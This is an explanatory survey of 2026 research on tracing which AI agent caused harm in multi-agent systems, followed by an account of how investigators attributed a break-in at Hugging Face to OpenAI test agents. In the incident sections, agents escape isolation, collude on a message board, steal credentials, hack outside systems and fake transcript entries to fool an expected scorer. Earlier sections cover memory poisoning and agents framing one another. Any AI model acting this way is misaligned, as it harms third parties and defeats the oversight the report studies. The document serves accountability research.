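Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied failures caused by a document planted in a shared memory store that three agents used to write business and medical reports. The document looked like a legitimate policy, and the agents followed it by including customer or patient identifiers that real rules prohibit. The document caused all 64 failures in the test.

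The team applied the three Who&When reading methods, with different results:

- Halving the log blamed the model in all 64 cases.
- Reading the whole log at once blamed the model in 32 cases and the memory in 32.
- Reading step by step answered "memory ambiguous" in all 64.

Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. An operator who accepts that the model is at fault will retrain it and leave the document in the store, where it will cause the same failure again. Their headline claim that the attribution system blamed the model every time is true of only one of the three methods. The 53.5% accuracy from 2025 is also a poor baseline, because methods in the original benchmark had to identify an agent and a step, while methods in this test chose between model and memory.

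The argument behind the result is stronger than the comparison. If a log doesn't record where stored documents came from, a sound model with a poisoned document store can produce the same log as a misaligned model with a clean one. Reading the log more carefully cannot tell the two cases apart, just as asking more questions about arrival could not show whether A4 or A5 was guilty.

Ahad and colleagues used replay to find planted documents. They removed stored documents one at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and reran the pipeline several times after each removal, continuing until the violation stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios in which the violation recurred. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but a sample that small is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 19%.

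In the three scenarios it missed, the agents kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone. The team attributes this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store from earlier reports. Removing a source does not stop the harm if the source has already affected other records.

### Removing and restoring messages

Removing one item at a time also fails when two items carry the same instruction, because either is enough to cause the harm. Chidichimo's method tests messages in groups. It starts from one harmful decision by one agent and the *N* messages that agent had seen.

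For any set of messages *S*, the method calculates h(*S*), the support for the harmful action. This is the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses that action over a stated alternative, kept within fixed limits. If *M* is the full set of messages, the method measures each message *i* in two ways:

necessity = h(*M*) − h(*M* without *i*)

sufficiency = h(*i* alone) − h(no messages)

Neither measure is enough alone, as these patterns show.

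| How the messages cause the action | Does removing one message stop it? | Is one message enough? | Smallest removal that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message does it | Yes | Yes | That message |
| Two messages work only together | Yes, either one | No | Either one |
| Two messages repeat each other | No | Yes, either one | Both |
| X works with either Y or Z | Only if it is X | No | X |

The search then has four stages.

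1. Measure the support with all the messages, with none, with each one missing and with each one alone. This takes 2*N* + 2 evaluations.
2. Start with no messages and restore them one by one, keeping each only if the support stays low. The messages still missing at the end are a removal that works. This takes up to 2*N* evaluations, because the method goes through the list twice.
3. Start again with no messages and add them until the support returns, then drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. This also takes up to 2*N*.
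4. Shortlist at most eight messages and test every combination of them, which takes up to 2⁸ = 256 evaluations.

The method takes at most 6*N* + 258 evaluations for *N* messages, or 354 for sixteen messages and 6,258 for a thousand. By comparison, repeatedly halving a chain of sixteen honest agents takes four questions, and the majority-vote plan takes 116 when each answer is true 70% of the time. The number of evaluations grows linearly with *N* rather than logarithmically because the messages may not form a chain.

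Unlike a question to a witness, an evaluation reads the model's probabilities directly, so the agent has no chance to lie and there is no need to repeat the evaluation to average out random lies. But each evaluation processes all the remaining messages, so the total text processed can grow with the square of *N*. The bound also covers only one decision, whereas a single witness may be able to answer questions about several.

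To check the results, Chidichimo reran the deciding agent without the smallest group of messages that the method had found. In 1,670 of the planted conversations, this cut the violation rate from 93% of reruns to 6%. Removing only the most necessary message cut it to 45%. Where three messages repeated each other, the rate was still 99% after removing one of them, but fell to 10% after removing the selected group.

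Repetition was also common when nobody had planted the messages. In a simulated software task, agents broke a rule by switching off audit logging in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The method could analyse 485 of these decisions. In 61% of the 485, several messages were each enough to cause the violation. Removing the selected messages reduced the violation rate across the 485 cases from 98% to 9%. In the cases with repetition, the rate was still 93% after one message was removed.

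The method is better at stopping harm than at explaining it. On types of task that Chidichimo had not used to tune it, it identified the exact planted group in 65% of cases with two interchangeable messages and 62% of those with two that worked only together. GPT-6 Astra did far better at this by reading the transcript. In the audit-logging cases, removing the messages Astra selected also left 9% violations, but Astra removed an average of 5.4 messages and Chidichimo's method removed 2.7. (Chidichimo works for Artificial Societies, which funded the study.)

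A message can influence a decision without being harmful. In recorded games of *Among Us*, in which players try to vote out hidden impostors, removing the selected information reduced certain wrong votes from 89% to 39%, but it also reduced correct votes against real impostors from 92% to 54%. An investigator still has to judge whether the influential message was false, forbidden or legitimate.

The sender of an influential message may also be only a relay. Chidichimo's method goes one step further back by checking which earlier messages made the relay's text more likely. In the audit-logging task, this raised the share of violations linked to another agent from 74% to 95%. Chidichimo did not test whether removing those earlier messages would have prevented the violations. If a chain has several relays, the search must continue further back.

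### Following unsafe code through relays

Yu and Cui (2026), in *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built such a search for agents that rewrite their own programs and copy functions from one another. The unsafe code let one type of request skip a confirmation step. The investigator has every agent's archived programs and their dates, but no record of which agents copied from which. The search reruns the archived programs but not the agents that wrote them.

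Suppose agent Q copies the unsafe function from P, changes some of its ordinary behaviour, and passes it to R. An audit then finds the fault in R.

1. Find the earliest unsafe version of R's program.
2. Shortlist the three other agents whose archives contain the most similar function.
3. From each, take its first unsafe version and its most similar version. Put each function into R's program and run the result on 23 test inputs and the safety check that exposed the fault.
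4. Keep only the functions that reproduce R's behaviour on every test, and pick the earliest.
5. Go to the first unsafe version held by the agent that this points to, and repeat the search from there. Stop when it finds no earlier match.

R's function matches the version that Q revised, so the search moves to Q. Q's first unsafe version still behaves like P's, so the search moves to P. Each step answers the direction question, "who sent it to you?", by comparing how programs behave instead of relying on an agent's answer.

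The search found the exact agent and program version, or correctly reported that there was no outside source, in 96.8% of 158 cases. An exhaustive comparison, which tests every version held by every other agent but never moves on from R, was right in 77.2% and often stopped at a relay. Blaming the agent with the earliest unsafe version was right in 42.4%, because other agents had often developed the same fault independently.

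Yu and Cui then ran the search on 34 new cases without changing any settings. The search was right in all 34, including four with no outside source, while the exhaustive comparison was right in 22. The new cases use the same kind of fault as the original ones, so they test the search on new histories more than on new faults.

The search was less accurate in a smaller test with two other faults, getting nine of eleven cases correct. Both errors involved relays. The fault was an approval check that applied only to risks above 0.8 when it should have included 0.8. The relay made a harmless change to its copy, which then behaved exactly like the code of an unrelated agent that had made the same mistake earlier, so the search identified that agent as the source. In one of the five errors among the original 158 cases, a time-saving rule ended the search at a relay. Without that rule, the search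 reached the true source.

### What a replay needs

The methods require different kinds of access. Yu and Cui's method requires every agent's archived code. The method from Ahad and colleagues requires the memory store and a pipeline that can be rerun. Chidichimo's main method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which companies that provide models over the internet may not reveal.

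A different model can sometimes be used to find the messages that misled an agent. Chidichimo tested this on commercially hosted agents that had been misled about whether a colleague was travelling. He used an open model to select the misleading messages, then questioned the original agents again with those messages removed. Their false answers fell from 58% to 2%. Repeating the questions requires the original agents to still be available with the same settings, which he could not confirm for some of them.

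The harm also has to recur in unchanged reruns, or its absence after a removal means little. If it recurs in a fraction *r* of them, the probability that *n* reruns are all harmless by chance is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To bring this below 5%, an investigator needs one harmless rerun when *r* is 98%, four when it is 58%, and 29 when it is 10%. Yun and colleagues had one incident suitable for a removal test. The harm did not recur in two unchanged reruns or in two without the suspect input, so the test provided no evidence about the cause.

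Rerunning stored code takes little computation. Yu and Cui's search averaged 59 program runs and 0.57 seconds per case, with no calls to a language model. Rerunning agents takes far more. The store in the planted-document study held 90 ordinary documents besides the planted one, so in the worst case the investigator would have to remove 91 documents in turn and run the three agents several times after each removal.

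### Which false reports replay defeats

On the chain of sixteen agents, replay could answer the arrival questions without any witnesses. The investigator replaces A8's message to A9 with a clean one and reruns A9 to A16. The harm disappears, so the instruction came from A8 or earlier. When A5 gets a clean message, the harm returns because A5 introduces the instruction again. Clean messages to A7 and then to A6 each prevent the harm, which leaves only A5. None of these studies tested this design, but four replays are enough if every agent behaves as it did the first time.

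A5's claim that the instruction had already arrived would no longer affect the result, however often A5 repeated it or however many colluders supported it. A false confession from another agent would not affect it either, nor would an honest guess from an agent that no longer had the original message. Replay adds little when a complete log shows a plain command, but it helps when agents reword the instruction or the influence is spread across several messages.

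An agent that behaves differently during the replay can still mislead the investigator. If A5 withholds the instruction whenever it is rerun, every clean message seems to prevent the harm, and the investigator ends up blaming A1. Rerunning the whole pipeline unchanged would reveal the problem, because the harm would not recur. This would show that the replay can't be trusted, but not which agent introduced the instruction.

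Replay does not protect against a false or incomplete record. When Yu and Cui deleted the true source's archive in 135 cases, their search identified the wrong agent in 128 of them and found no outside source in the other seven. An agent that controls its own log could also cause errors by adding false entries. Unless the log is tamper-evident, A5 could store a contaminated message that A4 never sent, and an investigator who relied on that copy would be accepting A5's false report.

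## Signed records that limit what an agent can deny

A digital signature would stop A5 from inventing a message and attributing it to A4. Each agent holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. A4 computes a signature from its secret key and the message text, and anyone with A4's public key can check that the signature matches the text. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail.

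A hash is a short value computed from a text in a way that makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each message includes the hash of the previous message, so altering, removing or reordering an earlier message causes a mismatch with the hash in the next one. A receipt is a signed statement in which the receiver gives the hash of what it received.

### One disputed handoff

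A4 says it sent a clean message, and A5 says the message already contained the harmful instruction. On the unsigned chain, the investigator could conclude only that one of them was lying.

| Record | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A4's signature | A4's key signed this exact text, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the text reached A5 |
| A hash chain | Which earlier message each agent named as its input, and in what order | Whether the agent really acted on that input |
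| A5's receipt | This exact text reached A5 | What A5 did with it |

If A4 sent the instruction, A5 can prove it by producing the message with A4's signature. If A5 added the instruction, it has no such message, but it can claim to have lost it. A4 can show a signed copy without the instruction, though it could have signed that copy after the incident. A5's receipt for the copy rules this out. In a hash chain, A5's message to A6 can serve as the receipt, because it contains the hash of whatever A5 named as its input.

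When agents sign every message, the investigator can trace a plain command without arrival questions. A4's signed message is clean and A5's contains the instruction, so A5 introduced it. If A5 and A6 collude, A5 could still make A6 appear to be the introducer by signing a clean message and passing the instruction to A6 through an unrecorded channel. But A5, A6 and A7 can no longer shift the blame to an honest A4, as they could on the unsigned chain, because they can't forge A4's signature on a contaminated message.

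None of these records shows why an agent wrote a message. A5's signature looks the same whether A5 made up the instruction, copied it in good faith from a poisoned web page, or obeyed a system prompt that an attacker had rewritten. The investigator needs a separate record of what A5 read to tell these cases apart. The signature also shows only that someone used A5's key, so anyone who steals the key can sign messages as A5.

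### Why a failed check implicates a link

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) combines signatures and a hash chain for systems without a coordinator. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle and delegates the rest to an agent of its choice. The delegating agent signs a message that contains the step number, the sender, the intended receiver, the work done, the work remaining and the hash of the previous message. The message also repeats the user's deadline and list of permitted agents. The whole trace travels with the task, so each receiver can check it before starting work.

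Some offences identify a single agent. An honest agent signs only one message for each step of a task, so two different messages signed by the same agent for the same step prove that the agent is malicious.

A failed signature check is harder to interpret. If A5 rejects A4's message and reports an invalid signature, A4 may have sent a faulty message or A5 may be making a false accusation. Only a third party that watched every exchange could tell which. Laws and colleagues therefore blame the link between A4 and A5, and justify this with a short proof.

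1. Suppose both agents are honest.
2. A4 then signed its message correctly and added it to a trace that had passed A4's own checks.
3. The network delivered the trace unaltered.
4. A5's checks therefore succeed, and A5 has no reason to reject the message.
5. So if A5 does reject it, at least one of the two is malicious.

The argument resembles the boundary-pair proof for unsigned chains and also holds for any number of liars. But it depends on step 3, because a network that corrupts messages would make honest agents look guilty. Similar reasoning applies when a task never comes back. The auditor collects every agent's copy of the trace and blames the last link in the longest valid copy.

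A false accusation does little to help an agent that introduced a harmful instruction. If A5 claims that A4's message was invalid, A5 has no valid trace to attach to its own message, and an honest A6 that checks the whole trace would reject that message. A5 can stall the task or damage A4's reputation this way, but it can't use the accusation to account for an instruction that reached A16 with a valid trace.

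### Sharing the blame and framing a neighbour

Laws and colleagues suggest a reputation scheme for identifying which agent in a disputed link is malicious. A malicious agent would keep appearing in disputed links, while its honest neighbours would build up clean records with other agents. They describe the scheme in one sentence and do not test it, and their threat model excludes collusion.

To see when the idea works, suppose twelve disputes occur and each adds one mark to both agents on the link.

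| Who causes the disputes | Marks for each malicious agent | Marks for each honest agent involved | Who looks worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, with six neighbours in turn | 12 | 2 | The malicious agent |
| One agent, always with the same neighbour | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Three colluders, with twelve different neighbours | 4 | 1 | The colluders, but with a third of the marks each |
| Three colluders, all with the same neighbour | 4 | 12 | The honest neighbour |

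Blame concentrates on the culprit only in the first case. A lone attacker can produce a tie by always targeting the same victim. Three colluders who target one victim and behave well towards everyone else can make that victim look three times as bad as any of them, because each colluder has one bad link and the victim has three.

Counting the different partners an agent is in dispute with is safer than counting its disputes. If at most *f* agents are malicious, an agent in dispute with more than *f* partners must be malicious, because otherwise all of those partners would be. With three possible colluders, the framed neighbour is in dispute with only three partners, so an investigator can't tell from the count whether it is malicious or all three of them are. An investigator who prefers the explanation with the fewest culprits would wrongly blame the neighbour.

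On a fixed chain the rule hardly helps, because no agent has more than two neighbours. If A3 and A5 each start a dispute with A4, an investigator who assumes a single attacker would conclude that A4 is guilty. If there could be two attackers, these disputes no longer prove A4's guilt, because A3 and A5 might both be malicious. Another dispute elsewhere, such as one between A8 and A9, would be needed to show that A4 is guilty. If A4 were honest, A3, A5 and either A8 or A9 would all have to be malicious, which would exceed the limit of two attackers.

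### What the trace reveals to an auditor

Laws and colleagues tried thirteen attacks on teams of four agents, each with one malicious member. During the run, signature and hash checks caught four of the attacks, such as rewriting the user's task, but implicated two agents rather than one. In the other nine, the malicious agent followed the protocol, and a language model read the verified trace and named one agent.

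The headline figure of 98% correct attribution counts a pair as a success if it contains the culprit. If such a pair counts as half a success, the average is 83%. Among the attacks that relied on the language model, the model named the culprit 99% of the time when the malicious agent had directed an innocent one to give a wrong answer, and 83% of the time when the malicious agent had passed on a false intermediate result.

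The team's prompt told the auditing model to assume an attack by at most one agent, so these figures do not show how often it would accuse an agent after an honest failure. Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. On seven of the attacks, the model found the culprit 96% of the time with the team's prompt, but only 64% with one adapted from earlier work on failure attribution.

### Evidence the agent did not write

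A signature shows who made a claim, but an agent can sign a false one. Ghosh (2026) proposed in *Proof-Carrying Messages* (*PCM*) that agents attach evidence from a source they do not control. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys and records each agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot write to. The log is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a record belongs to a log of a million records.

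The evidence falls into classes according to who produced it.

- The agent's own report of what a tool returned (called T1).
- A result reported by a separate program that ran the tool on the agent's behalf (T2).
- Records that only the signer can add, such as a named person's approval or a network monitor's report of a connection.

The receiver checks the evidence and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. T1 evidence can never prove a claim. The first version covers claims that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file.

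An agent can cite real evidence for the wrong claim because it chooses the names of its own calls. It could name a harmless file-reading request "refund-81-approved", have Alice approve it, and then cite her approval for a refund. PCM therefore requires the records that show what Alice was asked to approve. In an early test, a receiver still accepted her approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 refund, so Ghosh added a check that the approval covers the request being made.

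### How many lies got through

Ghosh built PCM-Lies, a benchmark of 926 messages from runs in which the tests, web requests and approvals really took place. The sender lies in 712 of them, for example by inventing an event, citing another agent's records or widening its own permissions. Ghosh compared PCM with plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, and with models of six schemes already in use.

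| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A, which checks nothing about the claims | 712 |
| A2A with a signed description of the sender | 712 |
| uAgents, which signs each message with the sender's key | 702 |
| Signed web requests with checks for repeats (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Receipts from a public log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, for payments | 509 |
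| AP2, also for payments | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Receivers using PCM accepted ten lies, rejected 626 and marked the other 76 as unproven. All ten accepted lies cited real events that were out of date. In five, a test suite had passed, but the code then changed and the suite failed. In the other five, the agent had since overwritten the file.

The comparison gives PCM an advantage. Ghosh wrote the protocol, its reference software and the benchmark, and added the six models, built from specifications, after seeing PCM's results. The payment schemes were not designed to verify software tests, and 450 of the lies concern tests, websites or files. After an earlier version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, Ghosh also fixed the flaws this exposed before the final run. Still, the table supports the narrower point that checking the sender's identity does little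 against a sender that lies.

This protection has drawbacks for honest senders. Of 83 honest messages, receivers accepted 69 in full and marked 12 as unproven because the sender had not claimed that an approval covered the request. They rejected the other two because the website had answered with a "not found" error, which the log recorded as a failed call. Receivers rejected a larger share of true messages that used unusual spellings or number formats, 18 of 35. A message with one claim takes up 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times its size without proof. Checking it takes about a millisecond, but the sender has to wait about a second for the log to update.

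### What stays unproven

PCM-Lies contains 72 claims supported only by the agent's own report, half of them true and half false. All 72 were labelled unproven, so the label does not distinguish an honest agent that ran a tool itself from one that invented the result.

PCM also cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. It therefore cannot prove A5's claim that it did not add the instruction, since A5 could leave out a record that contradicts the claim. An investigator with access to the signer's whole log would not depend on A5's selection, but would still depend on the signer, because anyone who controls the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log entries.

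### Grading responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records with a calculation of how much each agent contributed to a harmful outcome. It is intended for factories where language models direct machines and several companies may dispute who is to blame. Every message carries its author's signature, lists the earlier messages it responds to, and states its intended effect. Receivers acknowledge delivery, and the system regularly seals the record with a published hash.

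The calculation first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest groups of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. In the simple cases that make up the tests, the grade is

responsibility = 1 / (number of messages in the group)

A command that caused the harm on its own gets a grade of 1. If either of two commands would have been enough, preventing the harm means removing both, so each gets ½. The grades don't have to add up to 1. In the chain of sixteen, removing any message from A5 onwards would have stopped the instruction, so A5 and every relay after it would get 1. Audita labels faithful relays as conduits to distinguish them from the introducer.

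An agent with a high grade is culpable only if its own signed conduct also breaks a duty registered in advance, such as a duty to check a payment before passing it on. If no duty forbade A5 to copy instructions from web pages, A5 would count as a cause but would not be culpable. The finding therefore depends on which duties are registered. When Du and Chen changed only the registered standard, the finding on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

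Separating causation from culpability protects agents that others try to frame. An attacker with a valid key can issue a harmful command only when an innocent agent's message is present, and cite that message as the reason. The innocent message then becomes a real cause, and the harm disappears in an honest replay without it. Du and Chen staged 600 such incidents. The innocent agent's causal grade rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found that agent culpable and always identified the attacker.

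### Audita's results and costs

Du and Chen's first test used a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately inserted faults. They measured error as the total gap between the reported and true grades of responsibility. The practical version of Audita, which does not see the correct answers, had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.589 for a language model reading the log. In 138 of 145 failures, the true grades divided responsibility between an agent that made a mistake and the one that was supposed to catch it, which a method that names a single culprit cannot do.

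Audita made no errors on CulpaBench, its developers' set of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents. Language models averaged 0.30 to 0.34. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed nobody, but the language models always named someone, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

The perfect score shows only that the software computes what Du and Chen intended, not that courts or insurers would agree with the result. The benchmark calculates its true grades by rerunning a fully predictable simulation and applying the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses.

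In the tampering tests, forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record framed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed record, because they failed the checks. Deleting entries did have an effect, but Du and Chen report each grade as a range, and that range always contained the true value. Records also omit anything agents do in unrecorded channels. When the team moved 31% of the coordination to such channels, Audita failed to assign some responsibility, though it did not overstate any agent's responsibility.

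The records need little storage, at 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes per complete incident. Computing time is the tighter limit. An incident with eight interacting candidates took 0.92 seconds, and one with fourteen took 62.1 seconds. The time roughly doubles with each added candidate, so sixteen would take about four minutes.

### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes only the final text remains, for example when someone has pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) proposed hiding a signal in the text itself, a method they call implicit execution tracing.

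1. Each agent has a secret key, and a trusted auditor holds a register of all the keys.
2. As an agent writes, the system slightly shifts the probabilities of its next word, in a pattern that depends on its key and the preceding words.
3. The auditor later scores each stretch of text against every key.
4. The key with the highest average score indicates the author, and a change in the scores suggests where one agent stopped and another began.

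In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, compared with 74% to 84% for existing watermarking methods adapted to give each agent its own key. Language models that guessed the authors from the text alone were right for 19% to 32% of it. The signal did not measurably reduce accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

The method assumes that agents cooperate when they write. Nian and colleagues leave forged and suppressed signals out of scope, so a dishonest A5 that could write without its key might leave no trace. Heavy rewording also weakens the signal. If A16 rewords A5's instruction, the auditor would probably trace the text to A16, which only relayed it. A short command is also difficult to trace because it gives the auditor few words to average over.

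### Results on other researchers' benchmarks

Laws and colleagues used tasks from HiddenBench, an existing benchmark in which each agent holds only part of the information needed, and ran them on AgentNet, an existing multi-agent system. They chose the attacks themselves and adapted some from earlier work. Ghosh ran all the PCM tests on one computer. A second, separately written verifier agreed with the first on all 926 messages. This agreement is good evidence that the rules are clear, but it does not test them against lies Ghosh had not thought of.

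Du and Chen tested Audita on Who&When, the collection of failure logs used to test log reading. Those logs are unsigned and nobody can rerun them, so Audita ran without either of its main features. This reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models using the benchmark's own methods. It found the right step in 32.1%, within the models' range of 25.5% to 33.7%. Du and Chen acknowledge that their quantitative evidence is simulated and that they have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or production systems.

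Nian and colleagues used Who&When to test whether recovering authorship helps to find the cause of a failure. With the agents' names in the transcript, a method that read the whole log at once identified the responsible agent 54.3% of the time. Removing the names cut this to 4.2%, and restoring them from the hidden signal raised it to 24.5%. When the names stayed but the boundaries between messages were scrambled, the signal raised accuracy from 24.5% to 36.7%.

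## How investigators traced responsibility in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did not sign their messages to one another until the attack was almost over, so investigators had to use ordinary records to work out which agent had done what. Two reports published on 26 August describe how they did it. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), from METR and Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI.

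OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board that other agents had improvised, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. A language model that read the transcripts counted roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack, including those that only helped prepare it, for example by looking for exposed passwords.

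### Nine days from break-in to attribution

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and notice a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
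| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

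Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and knew that an autonomous agent system was behind them, but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its logs were also not enough to show who was running the system. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that the company built the timeline of events with an open model on its own hardware, because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

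Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in through an alert about a different attack. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the break-in. While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among its files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It also reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

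These matches are strong evidence because the two companies kept their records separately. Two agents may agree because they share a mistake or a script, but it is hard to see how either could have put the same credentials and the same account into both companies' files by accident.

OpenAI could probably have made the connection sooner. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. With hindsight, the company also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the reasoning agents write as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

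### From the company to the agent

Tracing the attack to OpenAI did not show which agents were responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their main evidence was a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

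The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues first received would have been a poor basis for identifying the agent responsible. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues searched it for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack and found only three. OpenAI later found six. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting every ExploitGym run in the period that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

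With the larger set of transcripts, the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a likely agent. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is slightly overstated, since one untraced message in a sample of 100 is consistent with the transcripts missing up to about 5% of the activity.

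The investigators needed the transcripts because the names on the board were weak evidence of who had posted. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of two of the most important agents. On 13 July some agents began signing their messages, and by the end of that day 19 agents had signed 429 messages. But a signature only linked a message to a name that the key's owner had chosen, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

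The transcripts had two weaknesses of their own:

- **Missing activity.** Some transcripts stop early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's working environment reset. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they have a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
- **False entries.** At least 96 transcripts contain actions or results that the agent had faked. All the examples the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

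The agents faked entries because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents did not seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning and often described the fakery openly there, which helped the investigators.

The board may also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to tamper with messages.

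### Which agent first proposed the attack

Neither report names an agent as the first to propose breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI says which of its two models the agents ran on but does not identify individual agents. Wijk and colleagues say their "understanding" is that the search for Hugging Face credentials began with PHASEONE10841, the agent that had started the main message board, but they do not say how confident they are. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials.

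| Step | Agent | How firmly Wijk and colleagues state it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the board for credentials, 9 July | PHASEONE10841 | As their understanding |
| Assigns the search to 38148c | MARB051 | As likely, based on one line of 38148c's reasoning |
| Finds working credentials and posts them, 10 July | 38148c | As fact |
| First obtains internal data from Hugging Face, 11 July | 38148c | As fact |
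| Alerts the board and organises a place for the work, 11 July | MARB051 | As fact |
| First runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | JAN183411 | As fact |

The evidence is strongest for the agents that carried out the break-in and weakest for those that suggested it. The reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues agree closely on the times of the three steps that both date to the minute or the hour. However, Wijk and colleagues report that 38148c found two credentials, while OpenAI reports 14. Their agreement is also less independent than that between OpenAI and Hugging Face, because Wijk and colleagues drew on OpenAI's data.

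PHASEONE10841 asked for credentials, which is not quite the same as proposing an attack, and may not have been the first to take an interest in Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents were already asking the board on 8 July for public material from the site. In May, agents doing unrelated work had used exposed Hugging Face credentials, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July break-in.

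The first agent to do something is not always the one the others copied. On 9 July, for example, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and its version spread. An investigator who went by dates alone would have credited the wrong agent. Yu and Cui measured the same mistake when they traced unsafe code by its earliest appearance. Wijk and colleagues could avoid it because the second agent's reasoning shows it coming up with the idea, and a later agent's reasoning shows it copying.

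The times of individual actions were also approximate, because the transcripts didn't record them. The team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When the team tested this method on known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could reverse the order of two proposals made on the same morning.

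An agent's prominence was no better a guide to its responsibility than dates were. The second PHASEONE agent, which took over the first one's work, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, but it did not start the search for credentials and was not one of the attack's main coordinators.

The idea of a single introducer may not fit this case well. A language model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. It labelled 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The team did not have time to check these labels carefully, but if they are roughly right, most of the agents had their own reasons to join once they knew the attack was possible. Neither report describes a replay with PHASEONE10841's request removed, which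 might have shown whether the attack depended on it.

### Causes before the first message

OpenAI looks for the cause in the test and the models' training as well as on the board. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which suggests that unsolvable tasks pushed agents towards cheating.

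OpenAI also reviewed the training of the internal research model that about 95% of the attackers ran on; the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned environment, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. If training produced the behaviour, identifying the agent that spoke first does little to establish who should have prevented it.

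Wijk and colleagues could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had handled the incident, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation, including the role of training, could take weeks or months.

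### Nobody questioned the agents

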